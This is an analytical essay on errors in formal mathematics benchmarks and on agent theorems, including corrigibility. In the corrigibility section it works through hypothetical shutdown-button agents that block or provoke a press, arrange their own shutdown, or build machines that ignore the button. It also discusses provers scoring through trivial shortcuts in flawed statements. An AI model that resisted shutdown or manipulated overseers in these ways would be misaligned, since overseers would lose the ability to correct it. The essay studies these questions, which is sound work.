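Sixteen statements were unprovable. In one, the task is to show that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778 for a real number r with ∛r + 1/∛r = 3. The Lean version wrote the cube root as the power r^(1/3). For negative r, Mathlib's power function follows a convention from complex analysis that makes this power half the cube root of |r|. So r ≈ −143.6 meets the hypothesis, because the cube root of 143.6 is about 5.24, half of that is 2.62, and 2.62 + 1/2.62 is 3. But r³ + 1/r³ is then negative, so the Lean statement is false.

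Simplified statements were far more common. Ospanov and colleagues labelled 88 statements "simplified" and 81 "excessively simplified", together 35% of the benchmark. Some of these are weaker than the intended problem. In one competition problem, the task is to find the maximum of AMC + AM + MC + AC when A, M and C are non-negative whole numbers that add up to 12. The Lean version requires a proof only that the expression never exceeds 112, not that it reaches 112, which it does when all three numbers are 4. In a 1983 IMO problem, the task is to prove an inequality and determine when equality holds, but the Lean version omits the second part.

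Other changes in these groups make a problem easier or harder to prove without changing its logical strength. In one problem, the translator wrote log₂ 80 as log 80 / log 2, which is the same number. After the reviewers restored the original notation, three provers they tried could not solve the problem.

At least one of the labels is debatable. The 1990 AIME, an American school competition, included an equation with three fractions, and the Lean version assumed that the denominators were not 0. The reviewers deleted these assumptions because the original problem didn't state them. But contestants would take for granted that the fractions are defined, so the version with the assumptions was arguably closer to what the competition asked. Without them, a prover has to rule out three extra cases in which a denominator is 0 and Lean evaluates the fraction as 0.

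The corrected editions may still contain errors. Ospanov and colleagues say they supply a Lean proof for every statement, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues count three counterexamples in each of the two corrected editions. A statement cannot have both a proof and a counterexample, so either one account is mistaken or they refer to different releases.

Human verdicts can also change with the question people ask. Poiroux and colleagues published 3,752 translations of ProofNet problems with a human verdict on each, and 1,142 of them counted as correct. *SemantEq* (2026) reviewed only positive verdicts in the test portion, so it could not reverse any rejections, and it overturned 102. Its standard was equivalence with a reference statement in Lean, while the original verdicts concerned the informal problem. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) used a third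 standard, whether one sentence of ordinary mathematics could describe both Lean statements, and kept 787 of the accepted pairs.

The audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* comes closest to measuring an error rate, since the maintainers drew them at random from everything not marked as open. They found 14 unfaithful statements and call this a lower bound. Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate could be between about 9% and 22%. Only half of the sampled statements are solved research problems. The rest are test lemmas, textbook facts and basic properties of definitions, most of which have Lean proofs. If all 14 errors were among the research problems, the error rate in that half would be 28%.

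| Benchmark | Statements | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet, Lean 4 versions | 371 | Examination by hand | 118 with mistakes (31.8%) |
| miniF2F | 488 | Examination by hand | About 40% with an error |
| *Formal Conjectures*, sample of non-open statements | 100 | Repository fixes, examination by hand and AI checks | At least 14 unfaithful (14%) |
| ProofNet, one Lean 4 version | 371 | Automatic checkers | 5 certified issues |
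| FormalMath | 5,560 | Automatic checkers | 141 certified issues |

The percentages are not directly comparable because each group defined errors differently, and the strictest also counted changes of notation. But where people read the statements one by one, they found problems in one seventh to two fifths of them.

### How errors move scores

A prover's benchmark score is the fraction of statements it solves. An unprovable statement counts toward the total but can never be solved, so it can only lower the score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 statements with certified faults that made them unprovable and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 of the corrected statements and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. Neither had solved any of the originals.

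Repairing impossible statements raises scores only modestly because a prover loses a point on an impossible statement only if it could have solved the correct version. The loss therefore depends on the prover as well as the benchmark. Of the 13 repaired statements in the test half of miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 5 and the stronger Goedel-V2 solved 8.

Weakened statements have the opposite effect and raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the provers they tested did worse on ProofNet# than on the uncorrected ProofNet, but they give no figures. The miniF2F review does give figures, and the table shows how many problems in the benchmark's test half each prover solved before and after the correction, using the edition closest to the original miniF2F. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, assuming that the three groups do not overlap.

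| Prover | 13 unprovable | 40 simplified | 45 excessively simplified | Other 146 | All 244 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 0 → 5 | 36 → 29 | 37 → 27 | about −1 | 179 → 166 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 0 → 5 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 24 | about −5 | 159 → 144 |
| Goedel-V2 | 0 → 8 | 37 → 33 | 42 → 36 | about −17 | 200 → 181 |

For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the three groups account for nearly all of the change. It gained 5 problems that had been impossible and lost 17 that had been too easy. The simplified statements had therefore helped it more than the overall drop of 13 suggests.

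The same explanation fails for Goedel-V2, because its gains and losses in the three groups almost balance. Most of its drop comes from the remaining problems. The reviewers changed over 300 statements across the two halves, and the three groups contain only 185, so the reviewers must have edited many of the remaining problems. Those edits may have made the problems harder for Goedel-V2, and some of the difference may be chance.

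Inflation is larger when the AI system also has to translate the problem. Ospanov and colleagues gave the informal miniF2F problems to an autoformalizer from the Kimina project and passed its output to Goedel-V2. The pair solved 77.5% of the test half counting every proof that Lean accepted, and 49.2% excluding proofs of excessively simplified versions. More than a third of the apparent successes were therefore proofs of much easier problems than the original ones. On the corrected edition of the benchmark, the two figures were 74.2% and 69.7%, so much of the inflation came from the benchmark's own wording.

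### When the two effects cancel

Suppose a benchmark has 100 statements, of which 80 are faithful, 10 are unprovable and 10 are weakened. The table gives invented results for two provers, A and B, before and after somebody corrects the 20 faulty statements.

| Prover and benchmark | 80 faithful | 10 unprovable | 10 weakened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, uncorrected | 40 | 0 | 9 | 49% |
| A, corrected | 40 | 5 | 4 | 49% |
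| B, uncorrected | 42 | 0 | 5 | 47% |
| B, corrected | 42 | 6 | 4 | 52% |

When the benchmark is corrected, prover A gains 5 problems and loses 5, so its score stays at 49% even though a fifth of the benchmark was wrong. But B scores lower than A before the correction and higher after it, because the weakened statements had raised A's score more than B's. Somebody who tested only A might miss this and conclude that the errors did not matter.

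In general, let u be the number of unprovable statements and p the share of them that a prover solves once they are correct. Let w be the number of weakened statements, and let a and b be the shares that it solves before and after the repair. Correcting the benchmark changes the number of solved problems by

p·u − (a − b)·w.

For prover A this is 0.5 · 10 − (0.9 − 0.4) · 10 = 0. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on miniF2F, the two terms are 5 and 17. They would have cancelled if the test half had contained about 44 unprovable statements instead of 13, at the same success rates.

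The net effect of errors on a score depends on the prover's strength. A weak prover solves few of the repaired statements, so p is small and the errors mostly raise its score. A very strong prover solves nearly every statement that has a proof, weakened or not, so a and b are both close to 1 and only the loss from unprovable statements remains. Errors should therefore narrow the measured gap between weak and strong provers. The miniF2F results agree, but the effect is small. After the correction, the gap between the weakest and the strongest of the five provers in the review grew from 32.0 to 33.2 percentage points on the test half, and from 19.7 to 22.6 on the other half.

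Unprovable statements also limit scores: with 13 among the 244 in the test half of the uncorrected miniF2F, no system can honestly score above 94.7%. *Formal Conjectures* notes that systems now routinely exceed 99% on miniF2F, so those results must come from editions in which at least most of these statements were repaired. Ammanamanchi and colleagues complain that papers often fail to say which edition they used, which leaves readers unable to tell whether a rise from 90% to 99% reflects a better prover or a better benchmark.

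The sample of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* is also a fixed benchmark, and its maintainers never repair a released version. The four unprovable statements limit any system's score to 96%, and at most two of the three weakened ones have a trivial shortcut. The other seven unfaithful statements are at least as hard as the intended ones, so they don't inflate scores. AlphaProof attempted all 100 statements ten times at each of two search budgets and disproved none, so these runs gave no evidence that four were defective.

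The maintainers conclude that the errors barely affect their results. This is reasonable for the scores themselves, which range from 22% to 68%, but less safe for close comparisons. Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean solved 68 problems and a development version of AlphaProof Nexus solved 66, each in a single run. Two trivial shortcuts that only Claude found would be enough to produce that lead.

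## Theorems about agents that prove less than their informal claim

Long before AI systems wrote formal proofs, researchers were proving theorems that were weaker than their titles suggested. Two well-known examples concern agents, meaning anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes. One is the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and the other is that rational agents maximize a utility function. Both proofs are sound, but in each the formal definition of a key term omits most of the term's ordinary meaning.

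### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that the designer of a regulator, such as an airport's control tower, must build a model of the system being regulated, which designers had treated as optional. They inferred that the brain, which regulates its owner's chances of survival, must model its environment. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Conant and Ashby's paper has more than 1,700 citations, though people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

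The formal set-up has four parts:

- S is the set of events in the system, such as the positions of aircraft. Each event has a fixed probability.
- R is the set of actions open to the regulator. A regulator is a rule p(R|S) that gives the probability of each action for each event.
- Z is the set of outcomes. A function ψ determines the outcome ψ(r, s) from the action r and the event s.
- H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z) is the entropy of the outcomes. It is 0 if one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes.

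A regulator is optimal if it makes H(Z) as small as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action r as a function of the event s, so r = h(s) for some h from S to R.

The proof first shows that, for each event, all the actions an optimal regulator uses lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that for some event s it sometimes takes an action leading to outcome z₁ and sometimes one leading to a different outcome z₂, where z₁ is at least as likely overall as z₂. Taking the first action slightly more often and the second slightly less would make the probabilities more uneven and lower the entropy, which is impossible because the entropy was already minimal. The regulator can therefore keep one action per event and drop the others without affecting Z, which leaves a function h.

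An optimal regulator does not need to randomize. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, a blog post that tries to reconstruct the paper's argument, calls the result "correct but trivial".

The theorem uses "good" and "simplest" in weaker senses than the informal claim does. Conant and Ashby first define good regulation as keeping the outcome within a set of good events, illustrated by a hunter shooting at a pheasant. They then switch to the entropy of the outcome, which does not depend on which events are good. If the outcomes are "hit" and "miss", the entropy is 0 whether the hunter always hits or always misses. "Simplest" means only that the regulator does not randomize, so a table with a million arbitrary entries qualifies.

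The greatest loss is in the word "model". Conant and Ashby discuss replicas of cathedrals, relief maps and subway maps, and find no natural boundary between models and other things. They even concede that it might seem possible to assert almost anything and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". Their own definition says that a regulator is a model of a system if its actions are a function of the system's states. In Lean, with ρ(i) for the regulator's action and σ(i) for the system's state on a shared input i, it could look like this:

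```
def IsModelOf {I S R : Type} (ρ : I → R) (σ : I → S) : Prop :=
  ∃ h : S → R, ∀ i, ρ i = h (σ i)

example {I S R : Type} (σ : I → S) (c : R) :
    IsModelOf (fun _ : I => c) σ := by
  exact ⟨fun _ => c, fun _ => rfl⟩
```

The second part proves that a regulator that always takes the same action c is a model of every system. Such a regulator can be optimal. For example, a control tower that keeps the airport closed always produces the outcome "no landings", so the entropy is 0, and it does this without observing any aircraft.

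The function h maps the system to the regulator, so the regulator's action may reveal nothing about the system, even though people normally expect to learn about a system by examining a model of it. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the regulator is "isomorphic" with the system. That would normally mean a one-to-one correspondence, but h may assign the same action to any number of different events.

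A proof assistant would have accepted all of this, because the definition is legitimate and the theorem follows from it. The name "IsModelOf" affects the proof no more than the name "goldbach" did.

### Wentworth's criticism and first repairs

AI safety researcher John Wentworth uses the opposite extreme as his example in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. A regulator that just copies the state of a complicated system also counts as a model of it, because the identity is a function.

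He also objects that the rule p(R|S) gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system, whereas the paper's first diagram shows a disturbance that affects the system and the regulator separately. The difference matters if the regulator's information is unreliable. Suppose that S is tomorrow's weather, with rain and sunshine equally likely, and that the regulator sees only a forecast, which is right 90% of the time in either case. The outcome is "prepared" if the regulator packs an umbrella for rain or leaves it behind for sunshine, and "unprepared" otherwise. Following the forecast gives the lowest possible outcome entropy, about 0.47 bits. (Doing the opposite gives the same value, since entropy does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones.) But when the regulator follows the forecast, its action is not a function of the weather, because it packs the umbrella on only 90% of rainy days.

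Wentworth's first repair is to give the regulator an input X instead of the state S and assume that X determines S. The original proof still works, and the result is less empty because the regulator must now act as if it had worked out S from X.

His second repair handles unreliable information by replacing minimum entropy with maximum expected utility. For each input x, the regulator picks the action with the highest expected utility. This choice depends on x only through the posterior distribution p(S|x), the probabilities of the system's states given x. Two inputs with the same posterior give the same decision problem, so a regulator without needless variation responds to them in the same way. In the umbrella example, the posterior is a 90% chance of rain after one forecast and 10% after the other.

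Both repairs show only that the regulator behaves as if it first computes the state or the posterior and then acts on it, not that it has a model inside it. Someone who packs an umbrella whenever the forecast shows a cloud symbol also behaves this way, without computing any probabilities.

### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth's main repair adds a memory. The regulator first sees X and stores some information M about it. Later it receives a second input, Y, and has to choose its action from M and Y alone. His result needs four conditions:

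1. The regulator maximizes expected utility.
2. Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to keep what it needs from the earlier stage.
3. The regulator stores as little information as it can while remaining optimal.
4. The second input can pose many different decision problems. For any two different posteriors, at least one value of Y must make the best action differ.

Under these conditions, the memory is the same for two inputs exactly when their posteriors are the same. Wentworth simplifies the proof by assuming a unique optimal strategy. Inputs with the same posterior then have the same optimal strategy, so a minimal memory does not distinguish them. If two posteriors differ, then by the fourth condition the best actions differ for some value of Y, and a regulator with the same memory in both cases would choose a suboptimal action in one of them.

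An example shows why the fourth condition matters. Suppose the evening sky indicates a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of rain. The regulator writes itself a note, and the next morning someone offers it a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. The regulator should buy the ticket if the chance of rain is higher than the price. If the price is always 30p, the note needs to record only "buy" or "don't buy", because the regulator should buy at both 50% and 90%. If the price may be 30p or 70p, the note has to record which of the three chances the sky indicated, because 10% and 50% call for different decisions at 30p, and 50% and 90% call for different decisions at 70p.

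This theorem restores much of what "model" means, since one can recover the probabilities of the system's states from the memory. But it does not require the model to have parts that resemble those of the system. The theorem would still apply if the note used the letters A, B and C for the three chances.

The conditions are also demanding, since few real systems are exactly optimal or store only the minimum. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) objects that the original theorem's premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". Without the third condition, an optimal regulator still has to distinguish different posteriors, but it may also remember irrelevant details, such as the colour of the sky.

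*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) replaces perfect optimality with a bound on failure. The agent observes its whole environment and receives goals such as "reach this state and then that one, or else reach this other state". The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities do not change over time. For every goal with at most n successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

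Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that one can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 1/2, δ is 10% and n is 51, for example, the error is at most about 0.11. Richens and colleagues offer the agent pairs of incompatible goals and infer from its choices which goal is more likely to succeed. As in Wentworth's theorem, the agent must carry a lot of information because it has to be ready for many tasks. An agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next action carries much less, and they prove that its choices imply no useful bound on P.

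The informal claim is that the agent "contains" a world model. The theorem proves that an outsider can compute one from the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. This is much stronger than the 1970 result, but it does not identify a component inside the agent that represents the world or show that the agent uses one.

### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

People who claim that rational agents maximize a utility function usually cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent that compares lotteries, which give outcomes with known probabilities. If the agent's preferences satisfy a few consistency axioms, one can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

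Some people take this as a reason to expect very capable AI systems to pursue goals. Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that this does not follow. If an outcome can be the whole history of what an agent observes and does, then every possible behavior maximizes some utility function.

The proof takes a few lines. Let π be any policy, so that π(h) is the action the agent takes after the partial history h. Give the agent 1 point at each step if its action is π(h) and 0 points otherwise, and define the utility of a complete history as the total number of points. With T steps, no history is worth more than T. An agent that follows π gets exactly T, whatever the environment does, so π maximizes expected utility. (If the agent can influence how long the run lasts, it might gain by deviating once and collecting points for longer. To prevent this, the points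 have to stop after the first deviation.)

Take an agent that makes two moves along a line, each one unit to the left (L) or to the right (R), starting from position 0. Its policy is to begin with L and then to choose R, whatever the first move was. There are four possible histories:

| History | Points for the first move | Points for the second move | Utility | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
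| L, R | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| L, L | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| R, R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| R, L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's actual history, L followed by R, has the highest utility. Even if a gust of wind turned its first move into R, choosing R next would still be right, since this gives a utility of 1 instead of 0. The same construction works for the other seven policies.

The central step is just as short in Lean:

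```
theorem rational_agents_maximize_utility {H A : Type} [DecidableEq A]
    (π : H → A) :
    ∃ U : H → A → ℕ, ∀ h a, a ≠ π h → U h a < U h (π h) := by
  exact ⟨fun h a => if a = π h then 1 else 0,
    fun h a ha => by simp [ha]⟩
```

H is the type of partial histories, A is the type of actions, and U assigns points. The theorem is trivially provable, though not vacuous. Despite its name, it has no hypothesis about rationality, and Lean does not check whether a theorem's name matches its statement.

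In the informal claim, "utility function" suggests something the agent wants, which one could describe without watching what the agent does. The formal definition allows any assignment of numbers to histories, including one chosen to fit the agent's behavior. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximize a utility function in the formal sense, but neither appears to want anything. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts his argument as "technically sound" but maintains that he misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals.

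The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not trivial, since it guides an agent that already has preferences among outcomes and must decide under uncertainty. But as Shah points out, most of its axioms concern probabilities. In a world without chance, they require little more than transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. An observer who sees the agent choose one history can always meet this requirement by attributing to the agent a ranking that puts that history first.

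### Restrictions that restore content

One remedy is to let utility depend only on the final state, which in the example means assigning one number to each of the final positions −2, 0 and 2. The numbers must differ, because an agent that values all positions equally has no reason to prefer one policy to another. With this restriction, the policy in the table no longer maximizes any utility function. The agent would choose R after a first move to the right, so it must value position 2 more than position 0. But then it has no reason to begin with L, which takes it to 0 when it could have reached 2. The policy's mirror image fails for the same reason, while each of the other six policies maximizes some utility function of this kind.

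This test requires knowing what the agent would have done after a different first move. An observer who sees only L followed by R can suppose that the agent likes position 0 best. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the corresponding point that any observed history is consistent with a coherent agent that ranks that history above all others.

The restriction also excludes preferences that people regard as genuine goals. Somebody may care whether they earned or stole their money, even if the final balance is the same. Shah argues that utilities over states can't capture everything of interest, and that there is no reason to assume an AI system will have such utilities. If the state is defined to include a log of moves that the agent carries, the final state contains the agent's whole history, and the trivial construction works again.

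Replacing histories with states isn't enough if rewards can still depend on actions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward function. The function gives 0 for actions the policy might take in that state and −1 for all others. This construction covers the policy in the table, which depends only on the agent's position. A meaningful restriction therefore has to exclude rewards for actions too, although effort and honesty are naturally matters of what an agent does.

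Another option is to require a utility function that ranks all policies correctly, not just one that puts the agent's own policy first. Suppose that each move earns a reward that depends only on its direction and on whether it is the first or second move. The rewards for the histories LL and RR then add up to the same total as those for LR and RL, so no choice of rewards can put both LL and RR above both LR and RL. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives a small example in which only 6 of 12 strict rankings of policies correspond to a reward function. The drawback is that behavior reveals only the agent's top-ranked policy, so the rest of the ranking has to come from another source.

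*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a formal study of whether rewards can express all goals, represents goals as preferences between probability distributions over finite histories. It does this to cover both tasks with a deadline and purposes that continue indefinitely. Restricting preferences to final states would lose some of this generality.

One can also allow every utility function but prefer simple ones. An agent with two actions and ten steps has 1,023 possible decision points, and a utility function copied from an arbitrary policy needs an entry for each. If the agent moves along a line and cares only about its final position, 11 numbers are enough. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use a related idea in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a system either as a device, by listing its output for each input, or as an agent, by giving the function it optimizes, and use Bayes' rule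 to calculate how probable each description is given the system's behavior. A utility function that only repeats the input-output list should gain nothing in such a comparison. However, the probabilities are subjective, so observers who start with different assumptions about which devices and goals are likely can reach different conclusions.

Shah expects that an AI system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually pursue goals, because such a function has to be fairly simple. Applying this argument requires knowing how the system works inside.

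The missing restriction may also come from how people build AI systems. Shah agrees that nobody would build his example agents, but notes that this is an empirical fact about people and not a consequence of the theorem. Training can also supply the restriction, because developers who reward a system only for results penalize it for wasting effort by going in circles, even though some utility function over histories would favor that behavior.

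Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence creates pressure toward goal-directedness, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. This is compatible with Shah's proof, which concerns a fixed policy, not how an agent changes over time. Stating Grace's claim in Lean would first require defining the process that changes the agent and what counts as a favored outcome. If an outcome could be a whole history, any behavior would again count as goal-directed.

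## Why loosely worded alignment conjectures are especially exposed

Alignment theory studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Its theorems can rest on definitions too thin for the conclusion, as "model" was in the good regulator theorem, and its conjectures carry the same risk before anybody has proved them. The argument that such conjectures are more exposed than ordinary mathematics has five premises:

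1. The informal claim leaves many choices open, and some of them make it trivial.
2. Mathlib has definitions for few of the concepts.
3. There are few solved special cases to serve as test lemmas, which are easy known facts that show whether a new definition behaves as intended.
4. Few people can review a formal statement.
5. The result matters because of what it implies about AI systems, so a proof under a convenient reading settles little.

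### Corrigibility, one clause at a time

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. The paper studies a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent first takes an action a₁. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation o that includes whether they pressed it. Finally, the agent takes an action a₂, which may be to stop. A utility function U assigns a number to each combination of a₁, o and a₂, and the agent chooses its actions to maximize the expected value of U.

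A loose conjecture about this model is "some utility function makes an optimal agent accept shutdown". In Lean it could look like this:

```
theorem accepts_shutdown {A₁ O A₂ : Type} (Press : Set O) (stop : A₂) :
    ∃ U : A₁ → O → A₂ → ℝ,
      ∀ a₁, ∀ o ∈ Press, ∀ a₂, U a₁ o a₂ ≤ U a₁ o stop := by
  exact ⟨fun _ _ _ => 7, fun _ _ _ _ => le_refl _⟩
```

The conclusion is that, after the button is pressed, no final action has a higher utility than stopping. The proof uses a utility function that always equals 7. Every final action then has the same utility, so an agent that stops is optimal, and so is one that smashes the button.

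To see what stronger versions require, suppose the agent has three possible first actions. The last column gives the programmers' own utility from finishing the work if there is no press.

| First action | Chance of a press | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50% | 10 |
| Block the button | 10% | 9 |
| Provoke a press | 90% | 9 |

Soares and colleagues list five requirements ("desiderata"). The next table adds them to the loose conjecture one at a time and gives, at each step, the simplest utility function that still satisfies all the conditions so far.

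| Requirement | Trivial witness it excludes | Trivial witness that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping after a press is one of the best actions | None | 7 for everything |
| 1. Stopping after a press is the only best action | 7 for everything | 1 for stopping after a press, otherwise 0 |
| 2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press | None of these | The same |
| 3. The agent has no incentive to cause a press | 1 for stopping after a press, otherwise 0 | −1 for working after a press, otherwise 0 |
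| 4. The agent builds other agents only if they obey the button too | −1 for working after a press, otherwise 0 | The same, with a further −1 for building an agent that ignores the button |
| 5. Otherwise the agent maximizes the programmers' utility function | All of these | None this simple |

The function that gives 1 for stopping after a press makes the agent provoke a press, because provoking one has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for waiting and 0.1 for blocking. Replacing the reward with a penalty for disobedience removes this incentive, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to do any work. The agent avoids the penalty by stopping, so all three first actions are worth 0.

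Not everyone would call the excluded witness a failure. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposes building agents that want to be shut down. Such an agent would press its own off-button if it had access to it, and if it learned to escape human control, it would shut down before it harmed anyone. Soares and colleagues object that these agents will manipulate people into shutting them down, which Goldstein considers a less serious problem. So the word "corrigible" also leaves open which requirements an agent must meet.

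The fifth requirement matters most, but only if maximizing the programmers' utility function must be strictly better than every other option. If it only had to be one of the best options, the penalty for working after a press would pass again, because all options that avoid the penalty tie for best.

With the strict form, the obvious candidate is to use the programmers' utility function when there is no press and to give a fixed reward c for stopping when there is one. (Working after a press is worth less than c.) The agent's choice then depends on c:

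| Reward c | Wait | Block | Provoke | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | Block |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Wait |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 | Provoke |

Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent will accept a loss to prevent a press if c is too low, or to cause one if c is too high. In this example, any c between 7.75 and 10.25 works. A prover could therefore prove a statement about one fixed table of numbers by arithmetic, but the result would be of little use for an agent whose prospects change as it acts. If the agent wins a lottery, for instance, continuing to work becomes worth more than c, and it has a reason to prevent a press.

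A technique called utility indifference adjusts the reward for each first action so that the expected utility after a press equals the expected utility without one. In the example, stopping is then worth 10 after waiting and 9 after blocking or provoking, so the agent waits. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will never give up any utility to change the chance of a press. A formalizer who took this as the definition of "no incentive to prevent or cause a press" would have a valid proof of requirements 1, 2, 3 and 5.

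They show with a coin toss why that definition is too weak. The programmers' utility function gives 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so an agent that only watches the coin has an expected utility of 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button when the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the no-press case is worth 10, and the adjustment makes the press case worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although it cannot change how the coin lands. In the definition's sense, it has no incentive to change the odds of a press, yet it arranges its own shutdown whenever it gets bad news.

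The technique also fails requirement 4. Suppose the agent writes control software for heavy machinery, and the programmers' utility function assigns 10 to the outcome if the machines ignore the button and 9.99 if they obey it. The agent will make machines that ignore the button, however much damage they would do after a press. If requirement 5 means that the agent must act exactly as a maximizer of the programmers' utility function would until a press occurs, no other utility function can help, because such a maximizer would choose 10 over 9.99. Under this reading, requirements 4 and 5 contradict each other, and a prover could refute the whole conjecture with these two numbers.

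That disproof would be as uninformative as the proof with 7. The intended question is how much an agent should sacrifice to remain correctable, and Soares and colleagues leave it open. They reject "at all costs" because such an agent might spend valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could be shut down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes a definite choice by putting five utility functions in strict order of priority, covering deference, access to the off-switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. Nayebi describes this as the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the "off-switch game", a standard model of an agent that a human can turn off. Whether it solves the original problem depends on whether one accepts those priorities, and a proof cannot decide that.

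### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, has worded one of its conjectures much more carefully. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a statement about reversible circuits that transform 3n bits into 3n bits. A reversible circuit always gives different outputs for different inputs.

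Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verification algorithm V, running in polynomial time, that takes a reversible circuit C and a string π of advice, such that:

- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

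(Polynomial time means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input, up to a constant.)

Property P would be an outrageous coincidence in a circuit without structure. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so about 2ⁿ of these inputs would be expected to give outputs that also end in n zeros. The chance that none do is about e to the power −2ⁿ, or roughly one in a hundred trillion for n = 5. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones. The advice π is supposed to contain such a reason, and V is supposed to check it.

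If a formalizer omits the second condition, V can accept everything. It needs no advice and does not have to look at the circuit.

If a formalizer keeps both conditions but omits the time limit, V can ignore the advice, try all 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and accept exactly the circuits with property P. For n = 100 this takes about 10⁶⁰ runs of the circuit, which is allowed when there is no time limit. Omitting the limit on the length of π has the same effect if V's time limit depends on the total length of its input, because a long enough string of padding as advice gives V time to try all those inputs.

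The exhaustive verifier also requires P to be rare, since it must reject 99% of random circuits. Jacob Hilton of ARC thinks it "very likely" that only a tiny fraction of circuits have the property, and would abandon the conjecture if that were false. P is rare enough under the fairly modest assumption that the outputs for any two inputs behave as they would under a truly random permutation. The number of hits then has mean 2ⁿ and variance at most 2ⁿ, so by Chebyshev's inequality the chance of no hits is at most 2⁻ⁿ, which is below 1% for n ≥ 7.

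ARC discarded two earlier versions of this conjecture. In the first, the surprising property was that a circuit with a single output bit always outputs 1. A verifier could test this by running the circuit on a few random inputs. If a circuit outputs 1 on only half of its inputs, it passes ten such tests with probability 1/1,024. Many natural kinds of random circuit also mostly compute a constant, so always outputting 1 would be no surprise. The second version, about circuits that never output all zeros, fixed the sampling problem, but the property could still be unsurprising for the same reason. In the current version, sampling is impractical for large n because a typical circuit produces a hit only about once in 2ⁿ attempts.

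Even this wording is ambiguous. The computer scientist Glauber De Bona asked whether "99% of random reversible circuits" refers to all circuits or only to those without property P. Hilton answered that ARC would accept either reading, since the two are equivalent if the fraction of circuits with P tends to 0.

ARC's conjecture is false if it is stated for every n and for all circuits, because it fails at n = 1. In that case, ARC's example of a random circuit has a single gate, chosen uniformly from the 8! = 40,320 permutations of the eight possible inputs. The circuit has property P if the four inputs ending in 0 all go to outputs ending in 1, which is true of 4! · 4! = 576 permutations, or 1 in 70. V must accept each of these circuits for some π, so it can reject at most 98.6% of random circuits, less than the 99% the conjecture requires. Readers in the field would assume that n is large,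 as they would for Ben Green's question about sums of two sets, but a prover given a literal Lean version could report a disproof.

The choice also affects ARC's remark that changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. NP = coNP is the claim, neither proved nor disproved, that if every "yes" answer to a problem has short, quickly checkable evidence, then so does every "no" answer. If the percentage refers to all circuits, the changed version is false, because V must accept the circuit that flips every bit. ARC's equivalence holds only if the percentage refers to circuits without property P.

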